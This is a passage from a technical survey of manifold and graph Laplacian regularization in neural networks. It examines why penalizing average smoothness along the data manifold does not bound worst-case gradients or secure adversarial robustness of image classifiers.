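| Convolutional, 3,000 labels | 3.35 | 2.28 | 1.83 | 2.07 |

The best place to apply the penalty depends on the network. In the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, penalizing a late hidden layer worked best with both 100 and 3,000 labels. In the two-layer network with 3,000 labels, the hidden-layer penalty made almost no difference.

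The penalty helped most in very deep networks. With 100 labels and no penalty, the error rose from 26.0% with two layers to 47.7% with fifteen. With an auxiliary penalty on every layer, the error fell from 18.2% with two layers to 6.3% with ten, then rose to 9.3% with fifteen. With all 60,000 training labels, the penalty reduced the ten-layer network's error only from 3.1% to 2.4%.

A network can do better or worse than a kernel machine with the same kind of penalty. On 2,007 digits with 50 labels, Weston and colleagues' network had an error of 15.8%, compared with 12.7% for LapSVM, a kernel machine. On a text data set, the network's error was 6.2% and LapSVM's was 10.4%. Both comparisons use parameters chosen by cross-validation, which Weston and colleagues consider unreliable on such small data sets.

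### Choosing neighbours by class

Later designs used the penalty even when every training example had a label. Tomar and Rose (2014), in *Manifold regularized deep neural networks*, applied it to the outputs of a speech recognition network. Their longer paper, *Graph based manifold regularized deep neural networks for automatic speech recognition* (2016), adds to the loss for each input x_i the term

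$$\frac{\gamma_2}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\omega_{ij}\,\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2 ,$$

where z_i is the network's output, ω_ij is a Gaussian weight, γ₂ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers the k = 10 nearest neighbours of the same class. Each input goes through the network together with its ten neighbours, so the penalty never lacks pairs. This made each pass through the training data five to six times as slow.

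If only inputs of the same class are linked, the penalty does not apply to a steep change between two nearby inputs of different classes. That suits classification, but it removes the penalty where a decision boundary may run close to the data.

Tomar and Rose fed features from a narrow layer of the network to an older type of speech recogniser and measured the share of words it got wrong. With the penalty, the average word error on spoken digits fell from 1.16% to 0.88% in faint background noise and from 7.03% to 6.59% in loud noise. On read newspaper text, it fell from 5.91% to 5.30% for clean speech and from 22.78% to 21.90% for speech with both noise and a different microphone. They claim relative reductions of up to 37%, but the largest in their detailed comparison of the two networks under noise is about 28%.

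They also compared distances between nearby speech vectors before and after the first hidden layer, using vectors not used in training. The penalized network brought neighbours closer together than the ordinary one, and the effect was weaker for pairs that were farther apart. This is evidence of greater local smoothness, but the measurement is an average over many pairs.

### Penalizing the dimension of the features

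In *LDMNet*, Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2017) penalize a different quantity, the dimension of a surface. They join each input x to its feature vector ξ, the output of a late hidden layer, and treat the pairs p = (x, ξ) as samples from this surface, which lies in a larger space. They argue that a network overfits when the surface has too many dimensions.

The dimension turns out to be a sum of squared gradients. Let α_j(p) = p_j be the function that reads off the j-th coordinate. Its ordinary gradient is the unit vector e_j, and its gradient along the surface is Pe_j, where P projects onto the tangent directions. Therefore

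$$\sum_j\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}\alpha_j\rVert^2=\sum_j\lVert Pe_j\rVert^2=\operatorname{trace}(P)=\dim\mathcal M .$$

The middle equality holds because ‖Pe_j‖² is the j-th diagonal entry of P, and the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto. The penalty's average over the surface is the sum of the coordinates' Dirichlet energies, which a graph Laplacian can approximate.

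Training alternates between two steps:

1. Build a graph on the whole training set, linking each pair p to its 20 nearest neighbours of the same class. Solve a sparse linear system for smoothed features, which are more alike for linked points but stay close to the current ones.
2. Train the network for two passes through the data, with an extra squared loss that pulls each feature vector towards its smoothed version. Then rebuild the graph.

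In the second step every image has its own target, so ordinary random batches work. The linear system has already accounted for the neighbours.

If the features are a differentiable function of x on the input manifold, the joint surface has the same dimension as the input manifold, however steep the function is. The dimension itself therefore cannot explain why the features improve. With a finite sample, the algorithm works by smoothing features between neighbours, much as the graph penalty does.

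Zhu and colleagues compared LDMNet with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. With 50 labeled CIFAR-10 images per class, accuracy was 34.7% for weight decay, 35.9% for dropout and 41.6% for LDMNet. With 700 per class, the figures were 61.8%, 62.6% and 65.6%. When they fine-tuned a larger network on all the training images, accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 88.2%. On the full MNIST set, dropout was slightly better than LDMNet.

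The largest gain was in matching near-infrared photographs of faces to ordinary ones, with fewer than 10,000 training images. Features from an existing face recognition network identified 74.5% of people correctly. Adding two layers trained with LDMNet raised this to 85.0%, while training the same layers with weight decay instead lowered it to 63.9%.

All these experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test data. Tomar and Rose's recordings are noisy, but the noise was not chosen to make the network fail. The results show that the penalty reduces overfitting when labels are scarce, but they do not establish ε-stability.

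### Why the graph carries little information about photographs

For adversarial robustness, the relevant distances are those within a perturbation ball. Photographs are much further apart than that.

Jin and Rinard give standard deviations of 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616 for the three colour channels of CIFAR-10, with values scaled from 0 to 1. For two independent images, the expected squared difference in one colour value is twice its variance. Each channel has 1,024 values, so the expected squared distance is about

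$$2\times1024\times(0.2470^2+0.2435^2+0.2616^2)\approx387 .$$

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, but this affects only how widely the distances spread around the average.

Two opposite corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 differ by 16/255 in every value, so their squared distance is 3,072 × (16/255)² ≈ 12.1, the largest possible within the ball. If the Gaussian kernel has h² = 12.1, it gives the corners a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and the two images a weight of e⁻³² ≈ 10⁻¹⁴. At that bandwidth, a typical pair of images contributes essentially nothing to the penalty.

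Nearest neighbours are closer than typical pairs, and the weight falls steeply with distance. A neighbour at half the typical distance would have weight e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003, which is about 26 billion times the typical weight but still only a thousandth of the weight between the corners. Near-duplicate images could have much larger weights, but they provide little information about the rest of the data.

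A wider bandwidth makes the weights larger but less informative. With h² = 387, a typical pair has weight 0.37 and a neighbour at half the typical distance has 0.78, so the graph hardly separates neighbours from strangers. If all the weights had the same value w, the penalty would be

$$\frac w2\sum_{i,j}(f_i-f_j)^2=wn\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2 ,$$

where f̄ is the average output. This only measures how much the outputs vary over the whole data set, and reducing it pushes all images towards the same answer.

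A nearest-neighbour graph avoids vanishing weights because it links each image to k others, however far away they are. Zhu and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing each distance by the distances to the two points' tenth neighbours. But the links are still long, since half the typical distance is about 9.8, almost 20 times the usual ℓ2 perturbation radius of 0.5. The penalty compares the outputs at the two ends of a link and gives no direct information about the points between them.

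Jin and Rinard conclude that the original regularizer "yields almost no information" in this setting. They argue that even if each image accounted for every point within 0.25 in each colour value, covering the input space would take 2³⁰⁷² images, and 50,000 images could not cover even 16 dimensions. This overstates the problem, because manifold regularization only needs samples that cover M. At d = 13, the lowest of Pope and colleagues' estimates for CIFAR-10, covering a cube at this scale would take only 2¹³ = 8,192 images. But the perturbation radius is 8/255, about an eighth of 0.25. Covering the same 13-dimensional cube at that scale would take about 16¹³ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵ images, so Jin and Rinard's conclusion still holds for stability.

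### Making neighbours instead of finding them

If the data contain no close neighbours, a method can create them. Lecouat, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with GANs*, use a generative adversarial network (GAN). It consists of a generator g, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. In their version the discriminator is also the classifier f. They assume that the generated images follow the data distribution and that small changes to z move an image along M. Then

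$$\int_{\mathcal M}\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f\rVert^2d\mu\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\lVert J_z f(g(z_i))\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where J_z is the matrix of derivatives of the classifier's outputs with respect to z, and the norm squares and sums its entries. To save computation, they replace the derivatives with the change in output when z moves a small step in a random direction. This needs no graph, and with 4,000 labels it reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 15.5% to 14.45%.

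The derivative with respect to z equals the gradient along M only if g preserves lengths, because it depends on how strongly g stretches each direction. Lecouat, Zenati and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold regularization with GANs for semi-supervised learning*, show the problem on data forming two circles. A small step in z sometimes jumps from one circle to the other, so the penalty pulls together outputs that may belong to different classes. Elsewhere, a step of the same size barely changes the generated point, and the penalty has almost no effect. Their revised method uses z only to find a direction, then takes a step of fixed length in that direction in pixel space.

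They also tested steps from real training images in random pixel directions. With 1,000 labels, the CIFAR-10 error was 17.50% with no penalty, 16.81% with random directions and 16.37% with directions from the generator. With 4,000 labels, the figures were 15.5%, 14.75% and 14.34%. Random directions are almost entirely normal to M, since at d = 26 only 26/3,072, or 0.8%, of their squared length is tangent on average. Yet they reduced the error by more than half as much as the generator's directions did. The generator's advantage over random directions, about 0.4 points, is comparable to the variation between runs. These errors were again measured on unaltered images.

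Other methods create the neighbour by perturbing the input. Jin and Rinard compare two randomly perturbed copies of the same image. Lee and colleagues (2015) use an attack to choose the perturbation, as does virtual adversarial training.

### Current uses

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses graph penalties mainly to learn from few labels, to learn useful features and to smooth noisy measurements. Much of it avoids pixel distances. For example, *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) links two examples strongly if they are likely to be altered versions of the same original, then penalizes squared differences between their class scores.

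Weston and colleagues had already suggested finding neighbours without measuring distances, for example by pairing consecutive frames of a video. Their method pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, which resembles contrastive learning, where a network is trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) restates HaoChen and colleagues' result that a standard contrastive loss is equivalent to a graph Laplacian penalty plus a term that pushes points apart.

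*Graph Your Own Prompt* (2025) builds one graph from how similar the network's features are for different inputs at a given layer, and another from how similar its predictions are. Training then brings the two graphs into agreement. *A Graph Laplacian Eigenvector-based Pre-training Method for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) includes the Laplacian penalty in a loss that trains a network to predict the smoothest patterns on a graph. *A statistical theory of graph regularization for RNA velocity near developmental bifurcations* (2026) uses the penalty to make estimates of how gene activity is changing more alike in similar cells.

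## Why does a small average gradient not bound the worst one?

All the penalties so far are averages over data points or pairs of data points. A small average still allows a very large gradient at a few points, and an attacker needs only one bad point within the perturbation radius of each input.

### What an average guarantees

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity can reach t times its mean on at most a fraction 1/t of the data. If the fraction were larger, those points alone would push the mean above its actual value. Suppose the mean squared gradient is 1. Then at most 1% of the data can have a gradient of 10 or more, since its square would be at least 100, and at most one point in a million can have a gradient of 1,000 or more.

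This is a guarantee for inputs drawn at random, and Ashlagi and colleagues use the same argument to bound average error. But it limits only the total probability of the steep points, not where they lie. A set of steep points with very small probability can therefore ruin stability everywhere if every ball contains some of them.

### The energy of a single spike

Suppose the data are uniform, with density 1, on a flat d-dimensional region. Consider a cone of height 1 and radius r:

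$$f(x)=\max\!\big(0,\;1-\lVert x\rVert/r\big).$$

Its gradient has length 1/r inside the ball of radius r and is zero outside. If ω_d is the volume of the d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the energy of the cone is

$$\frac1{r^2}\cdot\omega_d\,r^d=\omega_d\,r^{d-2}.$$

Halving the cone's radius r multiplies the squared gradient by 4 and divides the volume by 2^d. In three or more dimensions, the volume shrinks faster than the squared gradient grows, so the energy goes to zero as the cone narrows, although its height stays 1.

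| Dimension | Energy of the cone | r = 0.1 | r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/r | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2 | π | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 4.19 r | 0.42 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 2.55 r⁸ | 2.55 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.55 × 10⁻²⁴ |

In one dimension a small average does control the worst case. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|f(b)-f(a)|=\Big|\int_a^b f'(x)\,dx\Big|\le\sqrt{b-a}\,\sqrt{\int_a^b f'(x)^2\,dx},$$

so a function with energy E can change by at most √(Eε) within distance ε. A change of 1 within 0.1 needs an energy of at least 10. This holds for data on a curve, as long as the data are dense along it. Across a gap, where the energy gives slopes little weight, a jump is still cheap.

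Two dimensions are a borderline case. The energy of the cone is π whatever its radius, but a different shape can have less. Let f be 1 within distance r of the centre, 0 beyond distance R, and ln(R/‖x‖)/ln(R/r) in between. At distance s the gradient is 1/(s ln(R/r)), and integrating its square over the ring gives an energy of 2π/ln(R/r). This goes to zero as r shrinks, but extremely slowly. With R = 0.1, an energy of 0.1 requires r to be about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. *Properly-Weighted Graph Laplacian for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Calder and Slepčev, 2018) describes this by saying that a point has zero capacity in two or more dimensions, which means that a function can be forced to take a given value at one point with arbitrarily little energy.

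Pope and colleagues' lowest estimate of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10's photographs is d = 13, far above the borderline of d = 2. In 13 dimensions, the energy of a cone of radius r shrinks in proportion to r¹¹.

### A spike within reach of every input

One spike makes only the points near it unstable, but it adds so little to the average gradient that a function can have a spike near every point and still have a small average. Suppose the data are uniform on a ten-dimensional unit cube and every point belongs to class A. A classifier outputs B where f(x) > 1/2 and A everywhere else. If f = 0 everywhere, the classifier is correct and stable at every point.

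Now suppose we cut each side of the cube into 16 equal parts, which gives 16¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² small cubes, and put a cone of radius 0.001 at the centre of each. Every point in the cube is within half a small cube's diagonal, √10/32 ≈ 0.099, of the nearest centre. At ε = 0.1, every ball therefore contains the tip of a cone, where the classifier outputs B.

- The total energy is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹².
- The share of points with a gradient of 1,000 is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, exactly the most that Markov's inequality allows.
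- The classifier is wrong on about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of the data, far too little for any test set to detect.
- It is ε-stable nowhere, so its robust accuracy is zero.

A graph penalty would probably miss the cones. If it used 50,000 random samples, the chance that any of them fell inside a cone would be about 10⁻¹³, and if none did, the penalty would be exactly zero. The cones lie entirely on the data manifold, so the failure does not come from directions normal to it.

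### Spikes around labeled points

The calculation shows that low energy permits spikes. In semi-supervised learning with few labels, training also produces them. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, kept the number of labeled points fixed and let the number of unlabeled points grow. Their model had to match the labels exactly and otherwise minimise the graph penalty, with no ambient term. They proved that in two or more dimensions the limiting energy can be made arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the labels are, by a nearly constant function with a narrow spike at each labeled point. Replacing the exact constraint with a squared loss does not help, because the spikes fit the labels perfectly.

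They demonstrated this with 3,000 points from two round clusters in the plane, with centres four standard deviations apart. Two points in each cluster were labelled, −1 in one cluster and +1 in the other. The fitted values were almost the same everywhere, and classifying points by sign gave an error of 45%, compared with 50% for guessing. A better cut-off would have separated the clusters reasonably well, but choosing it requires extra information, such as the size of each class. When they stopped an iterative solver after 1,000 steps, before it had fully minimised the penalty, the error was only 17.1%.

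A random walk explains why the solution is so flat. The walker moves from node to node, choosing each link with probability proportional to its weight. The solution at a node equals the probability that a walker starting there reaches a +1 label first, minus the probability that it reaches a −1 label first. When unlabeled points vastly outnumber labeled ones, the walker wanders through the whole graph before meeting any label, so its starting point has almost no effect on which label it reaches first.

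Spikes form at labeled points because they reduce the loss there. They would not reduce it elsewhere, so this is not a direct model of adversarial examples, but it does show that the graph penalty alone cannot prevent spikes that lower the loss. Belkin and colleagues' full objective guards against spikes better because its ambient term penalizes the kernel norm ‖f‖_K. With a Gaussian kernel, |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖_K √(2 − 2K(x, x′)) for any two inputs, so a bound on the norm rules out narrow spikes. Deep networks have only weight decay in place of the ambient term.

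### How many labels prevent the spikes?

*Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) studies the case where the number of labels grows with the data. The solution collapses to a constant with spikes when β, the share of points with labels, is far below h², where h is the bandwidth. It approaches a well-behaved limit when β is far above h² and the graph meets some further conditions.

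The energy of the spikes suggests why h² is the threshold. When the graph penalty is scaled to approach the energy, a function that is 1 at a single node and 0 at all the others has a penalty of roughly 1/(nh²). With βn labels, the total penalty of the spikes is about β/h², which is negligible if β is much smaller than h². The random walk gives the same threshold. Each step covers a distance of about h, and the walker needs about 1/β steps to find a label, so it typically travels about h/√β. If that distance is short compared with the size of the data region, the prediction at each point is an average of nearby labels. Calder and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order h/√β, up to a logarithmic factor.

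They also tested the method on all 70,000 MNIST digits, with between 1 and 512 labels per class. Theory predicts that the error falls as the number of labels to the power −0.5. The fitted exponents were −0.53, −0.51 and −0.49 for graphs with 10, 20 and 30 neighbours per image. These fits support the theory less than they seem to, because the exponent varied widely with the number of labels. It was about −0.17 between one and two labels per class, −1 between 4 and 16, and −0.15 between 64 and 512.

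When every training image has a label, β = 1 and this kind of collapse does not occur. But the theorem concerns only values at the graph's nodes, and an attacker's inputs are usually not nodes.

### Penalizing higher powers of the gradient

A natural remedy is to penalize steep slopes more heavily. El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*, replace the squared differences in the graph penalty with p-th powers. As the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks, the penalty becomes proportional to

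$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^p\,\rho(x)^2\,dx ,$$

where ρ is the density of the data (the letter p now stands for the exponent). A cone of radius r in a region of density 1 has a p-th power energy of ω_d r^(d−p). If p is below d, narrow cones are still almost free. At p = d their energy does not depend on r, and a logarithmic shape brings it down to zero, as in two dimensions with p = 2. Above d, narrow cones become expensive. El Alaoui and colleagues conclude that solutions with few labels are degenerate for p ≤ d and smooth for p ≥ d + 1.

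For p > d there is a true worst-case bound. Flores Rios, Calder and Lerman (2019), in *Algorithms for ℓp-Based Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, cite it as Morrey's inequality. For points that are closer together than they are to the edge of the region, it gives

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\Big(\int\lVert\nabla f\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p}\lVert x-y\rVert^{\,1-d/p}.$$

The ordinary energy gives no such guarantee, but the guarantee is weak when p is only slightly above d. For d = 13 and p = 14, the last factor is the distance raised to the power 1/14, so making the distance a thousand times smaller lowers the bound by only 39%.

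The bound also applies to the integral, and a graph penalty may not inherit it. Slepčev and Thorpe (2017) set out to confirm the threshold in *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* and discovered that spikes can appear even when p > d. A function that is 1 at one node and 0 elsewhere has a graph penalty of order 1/(nh^p). If h shrinks so slowly that nh^p grows without limit, this penalty vanishes and the labels have no effect on the limit. For d ≥ 3, the solutions approach the right limit only if

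$$\Big(\frac{\log n}n\Big)^{1/d}\ll h\ll\Big(\frac1n\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The lower limit keeps the graph connected, and the upper one prevents spikes. Slepčev and Thorpe also prove a bound on the largest difference in output between data points within a distance of order h. The p-th power of this difference is at most a constant times nh^p times the penalty. A low penalty therefore controls individual differences only if nh^p is not too large.

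These conditions are hard to satisfy in high dimensions. If we ignore the unspecified constants, no bandwidth satisfies both the lower and upper limits at d = 13 and p = 14 until n exceeds about 10²⁴. A larger p widens the range of possible bandwidths.

Two other remedies keep the squared penalty. Calder and Slepčev multiply the weights near each labeled point by the distance to that point raised to the power −α. The energy of a cone of radius r centred on the label then scales as r^(d−2−α), which grows as the cone narrows if α > d − 2. This removes the spikes at labels and keeps the problem linear, but it does not reduce steep slopes elsewhere. In *Large Data and Zero Noise Limits of Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Dunlop, Slepčev and colleagues (2018) raise the graph Laplacian to a power, which penalizes higher derivatives. With a fixed number of labels, that power must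 exceed d/2, or 6.5 for d = 13, and the bandwidth again has an upper limit.

### The trade-off at p = ∞

As p goes to infinity, the p-th root of the penalty approaches the largest gradient anywhere in the region. Minimising this largest gradient, which is called Lipschitz learning, removes the spikes entirely. But the largest gradient does not depend on the density, so the unlabeled points no longer influence where the function changes.

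El Alaoui and colleagues show that in one dimension, the solution between two labeled points satisfies (p − 1)ρf″ + 2ρ′f′ = 0, so its slope is proportional to ρ^(−2/(p−1)). If the density ρ falls to a tenth, the slope becomes 100 times as steep with p = 2 and about 1.6 times as steep with p = 11. At p = ∞, the solution is a straight line whatever the density.

They give an example in which this does harm. The data lie between −1 and 1, with a sparse stretch of half-width g around zero where the density is only √g. The true function is −1 to the left of this stretch, 1 to the right, and rises linearly across it. Its largest slope, 1/g, grows without limit as g shrinks, but its squared penalty is always (1/g²) × g × 2g = 2. With label noise of variance σ², the bound on the squared error is of order (σ²/n)^(2/3) for p = 2 and (σ²/(gn))^(2/3) for p = ∞, where n is the number of labeled points.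 At g = 0.001, the second bound is 100 times the first. These are only upper bounds, so they do not prove that p = ∞ is worse. In simulations, though, the error for p = ∞ rose as g shrank, while the error for p = 2 stayed the same.

El Alaoui and colleagues therefore recommend p = d + 1, the smallest whole number that avoids spikes, because it keeps the solution as sensitive to the density as possible. Flores Rios and colleagues add that the solution stops depending on the density at p = ∞ if the graph links all points within a fixed distance, but not if it links each point to its k nearest neighbours and makes the links mutual.

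Limiting the slope at every point ignores the data density. This partly helps robustness, since an attacker can move an input into a sparse region as easily as into a dense one. But it also prevents the function from changing sharply in the gap between two classes, and it makes training a different and harder problem.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

Even a small network can produce a trillion separate spikes much like these cones. The tent function T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and it needs only two ReLU units. Applying it five times in a row gives 16 evenly spaced peaks. Doing this for each of ten coordinates takes 100 units. One more unit can add the ten results and output zero except where all ten are very close to a peak. This network of 101 units has a spike in each of the 16¹⁰ small cubes. The spikes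 have flat faces instead of round ones, but the energy is still tiny.

Gradient descent is very unlikely to find such a network, so a better version of the objection is that trained functions are fairly regular. Suppose the gradient of f is G-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most G per unit of distance, and that it reaches its greatest length M at a point x₀. At distance s from x₀ the gradient is then at least M − Gs, so it stays above zero throughout a ball of radius M/G. If this ball lies inside the data region and the density is 1,

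$$\int\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2\;\ge\;\int_{\lVert x-x_0\rVert\le M/G}\big(M-G\lVert x-x_0\rVert\big)^2dx\;=\;\frac{2\,\omega_d}{(d+1)(d+2)}\cdot\frac{M^{d+2}}{G^d}.$$

A low average energy therefore limits the worst gradient once G is known. The bound does not apply to the cones in the example because their gradient jumps at the tip and at the base. Even if a spike of height 1 and radius 0.001 were rounded, G would be at least a million.

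Because of the exponent d + 2, halving the guaranteed bound on the peak gradient at d = 10 requires reducing the energy by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096. At d = 26, the top of Pope and colleagues' range for CIFAR-10, the factor is about 270 million. With d = 10 and G = 1,000, an energy of 1 allows a peak gradient of about 415, and an energy of one millionth still allows about 131. Guaranteeing that the output changes by less than 1 within a distance of 0.1 requires a peak below 10, and therefore an energy below 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

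Even this bound does not apply to ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions, so no finite G exists unless the network is linear. A region with slope M and volume V contributes M²V to the energy, which can be small even when M is large because V can be extremely small.

The objection is still reasonable as a claim about typical networks. Training may tend to produce functions whose average and worst gradients rise and fall together, in which case lowering the average would help in practice. Experiments would have to establish this, because it depends on the training method and the data and does not follow from the size of the penalty.

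### Two reasons to expect smoothness to help

Jin and Rinard accept that the two properties differ, but give two theoretical reasons why smoothness should still help with stability. The first is that perfect smoothness implies perfect stability. If the energy is exactly zero and f is continuous, f is constant on each connected piece of the data manifold, so no perturbation along a piece can change the predicted class.

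This is correct, but it is of little use for functions that are only nearly smooth. The function with 16¹⁰ cones has an energy of 2.8 × 10⁻¹² and is stable nowhere. Narrowing the cones brings the energy arbitrarily close to zero without making the function stable anywhere. The guarantee improves steadily as the energy falls only in one dimension, where the change within distance ε is at most √(Eε). Even zero energy does not guarantee stability everywhere if two pieces with different classes come within ε of each other, because a ball of radius ε around a point on one piece can then contain points of the other.

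The second reason is that smoothness and stability converge as ε goes to zero. For a fixed, sufficiently smooth f, the largest change within a very small distance ε of x is approximately ε times the length of the gradient at x. If the perturbations stay on the manifold,

$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\int_{\mathcal M}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^2\,d\mu(x)\;\longrightarrow\;\int_{\mathcal M}\lVert\nabla_{\mathcal M}f(x)\rVert^2\,d\mu(x).$$

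The worst case within each ball does become part of the energy in this limit. The result is still an average over x, however, and how small ε must be depends on f. For the function with cones, ε has to be well below their radius of 0.001. At larger radii, the share of unstable points climbs steeply while the energy stays the same:

| Perturbation radius ε | Share of points that are not ε-stable |
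|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000005% |
| 0.03 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 100% |

Stability is also trivial at very small radii, because any continuous classifier, however steep, is ε-stable at every point off its decision boundary if ε is small enough. In practice the radius is fixed, and the penalty does not prevent the trained function from varying over shorter distances. The convergence proof in Jin and Rinard's appendix also covers only vanishing radii. It shows that a graph Laplacian built from randomly perturbed copies of the data has the same limit as the original, provided the perturbations are smaller than the bandwidth. But the bandwidth must shrink to zero for the penalty to approach the average energy, so the perturbation radius must too.

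## What does the penalty leave unconstrained away from the manifold?

The spikes in the previous section all lay on the data manifold M. Bounding the slope at every point of M, instead of on average, would rule them out. This bound would still not make a classifier ε-stable, because it doesn't limit the slope in directions normal to M.

### Smooth along the data, steep across it

Take two input variables and let the data lie on the line x₂ = 0. Consider the function

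$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tanh(x_1)+Kx_2$$

and a classifier that outputs the positive class where f > 0. If the true class is positive exactly when x₁ > 0, the classifier is correct at every point of the line. The slope along the line is 1 − tanh²(x₁), which never exceeds 1, so f even meets Cerviño and colleagues' condition of a fixed bound at every point of M. The average energy is the average of this slope squared and does not depend on K. Neither does the graph penalty, because Kx₂ is zero at every data point.

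With K = 100, a step of 0.03 off the line changes the output by 3. Even a step of 0.01 changes it by 1, which is enough to change the predicted class anywhere on the line because tanh(x₁) always lies between −1 and 1. The classifier is therefore 100% accurate but not ε-stable at any point on the line for ε = 0.01.

Small slopes in many normal directions can combine into a large one. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) studies manifold geometry using dSprites, a set of computer-generated 64 × 64 images. Each shape varies only in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position, so its manifold has dimension d = 4 in an ambient space of dimension D = 4,096. This leaves 4,092 normal directions at each point. If f has a slope of 0.1 in each of these directions, its steepest normal slope is 0.1 × √4092 ≈ 6.4.

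### Why training does not flatten the normal directions

If the data lie in a flat subspace P, ordinary gradient descent cannot remove a useless term like Kx₂.

Each unit i in the first layer computes w_i·x + b_i. A loss that uses the network's outputs at the data points x₁, …, x_n depends on w_i only through these n numbers, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{w_i}L=\sum_{j=1}^n a_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial(w_i\cdot x_j+b_i)} .$$

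Every x_j lies in P, so the sum does too. If we split w_i into a part in P and a normal part w_i^⊥, training changes only the part in P, so w_i^⊥ keeps its random initial value. The normal part has no effect on the output at any data point, but it determines how steeply the output changes in normal directions.

Adding the graph penalty or the average energy makes no difference, because the graph penalty also uses only outputs at data points, and the tangent gradient in the average energy depends only on the part of w_i in P. The argument also covers penalties on hidden layers. For example, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train each layer to reach a target ratio of between-class to within-class distances. They report that accuracy falls more slowly under attack than in an ordinary network, but they attack with the fast gradient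 sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step and so gives a looser upper estimate of robust accuracy than PGD.

Weight decay is an exception. It multiplies w_i^⊥ by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 61% of w_i^⊥ remains after 10,000 steps and 2% after 78,200 steps, which is 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The decay is usually slower than this because η usually falls during training. Adam can also change w_i^⊥ if P does not line up with the coordinate axes, because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

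### How large is the leftover slope?

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked this out for a network with one hidden layer,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x).$$

The weights w_i start as Gaussian vectors with variance 1/D per coordinate, each u_i is fixed at ±1/√m, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. This setup comes from work that followed up on *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), whose experiments suggested that a trained network's decision boundary stays close to the data manifold.

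At a point x in P, let k be the number of active units, those with w_i·x ≥ 0. The normal part of the gradient is the sum of u_i w_i^⊥ over these units. Training never used the vectors w_i^⊥, so they are still independent Gaussians, and the squared length of the sum averages k(D − d)/(mD). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−(D−d)/16),

$$\lVert\text{normal part of }\nabla N(x)\rVert\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,(D-d)}{2\,m\,D}} .$$

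With half of the units active, D = 3,072, and d = 26, the bound is about 0.5. Where the output is 1, a slope of 0.5 suggests that a step of length 2 could change the class. By comparison, an input whose entries have size 1 has length √3072 ≈ 55.

A steep gradient at x does not prove that the class changes nearby, since the slope may flatten out. A second theorem in the paper fills this gap. It constructs one direction, the sum of w_i^⊥ over units with negative u_i minus the sum over units with positive u_i, and shows that moving far enough along it, forwards or backwards, changes the predicted class of any point in P. The required distance is at most

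$$8\sqrt2\,|N(x)|\cdot\frac m{k'}\cdot\sqrt{\frac D{D-d}},$$

where k′ counts the active units that push against the current prediction. The bound does not grow with D if k′/m and d/D stay fixed, whereas the length of a typical input grows as √D. In high enough dimensions the perturbation is therefore relatively small.

This theorem is weak at realistic sizes. If a quarter of the units count towards k′, the distance can be 45 times the output, which is no longer small compared with 55. The proof also requires D − d ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden units when there are 3,046 normal directions. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique.

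Their experiments suggest that the effect does not depend on it. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace and attacked 200 points with PGD. Starting from smaller first-layer weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for attacks normal to the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference for attacks within the subspace. This matches the derivation, in which smaller initial weights leave a smaller normal slope.

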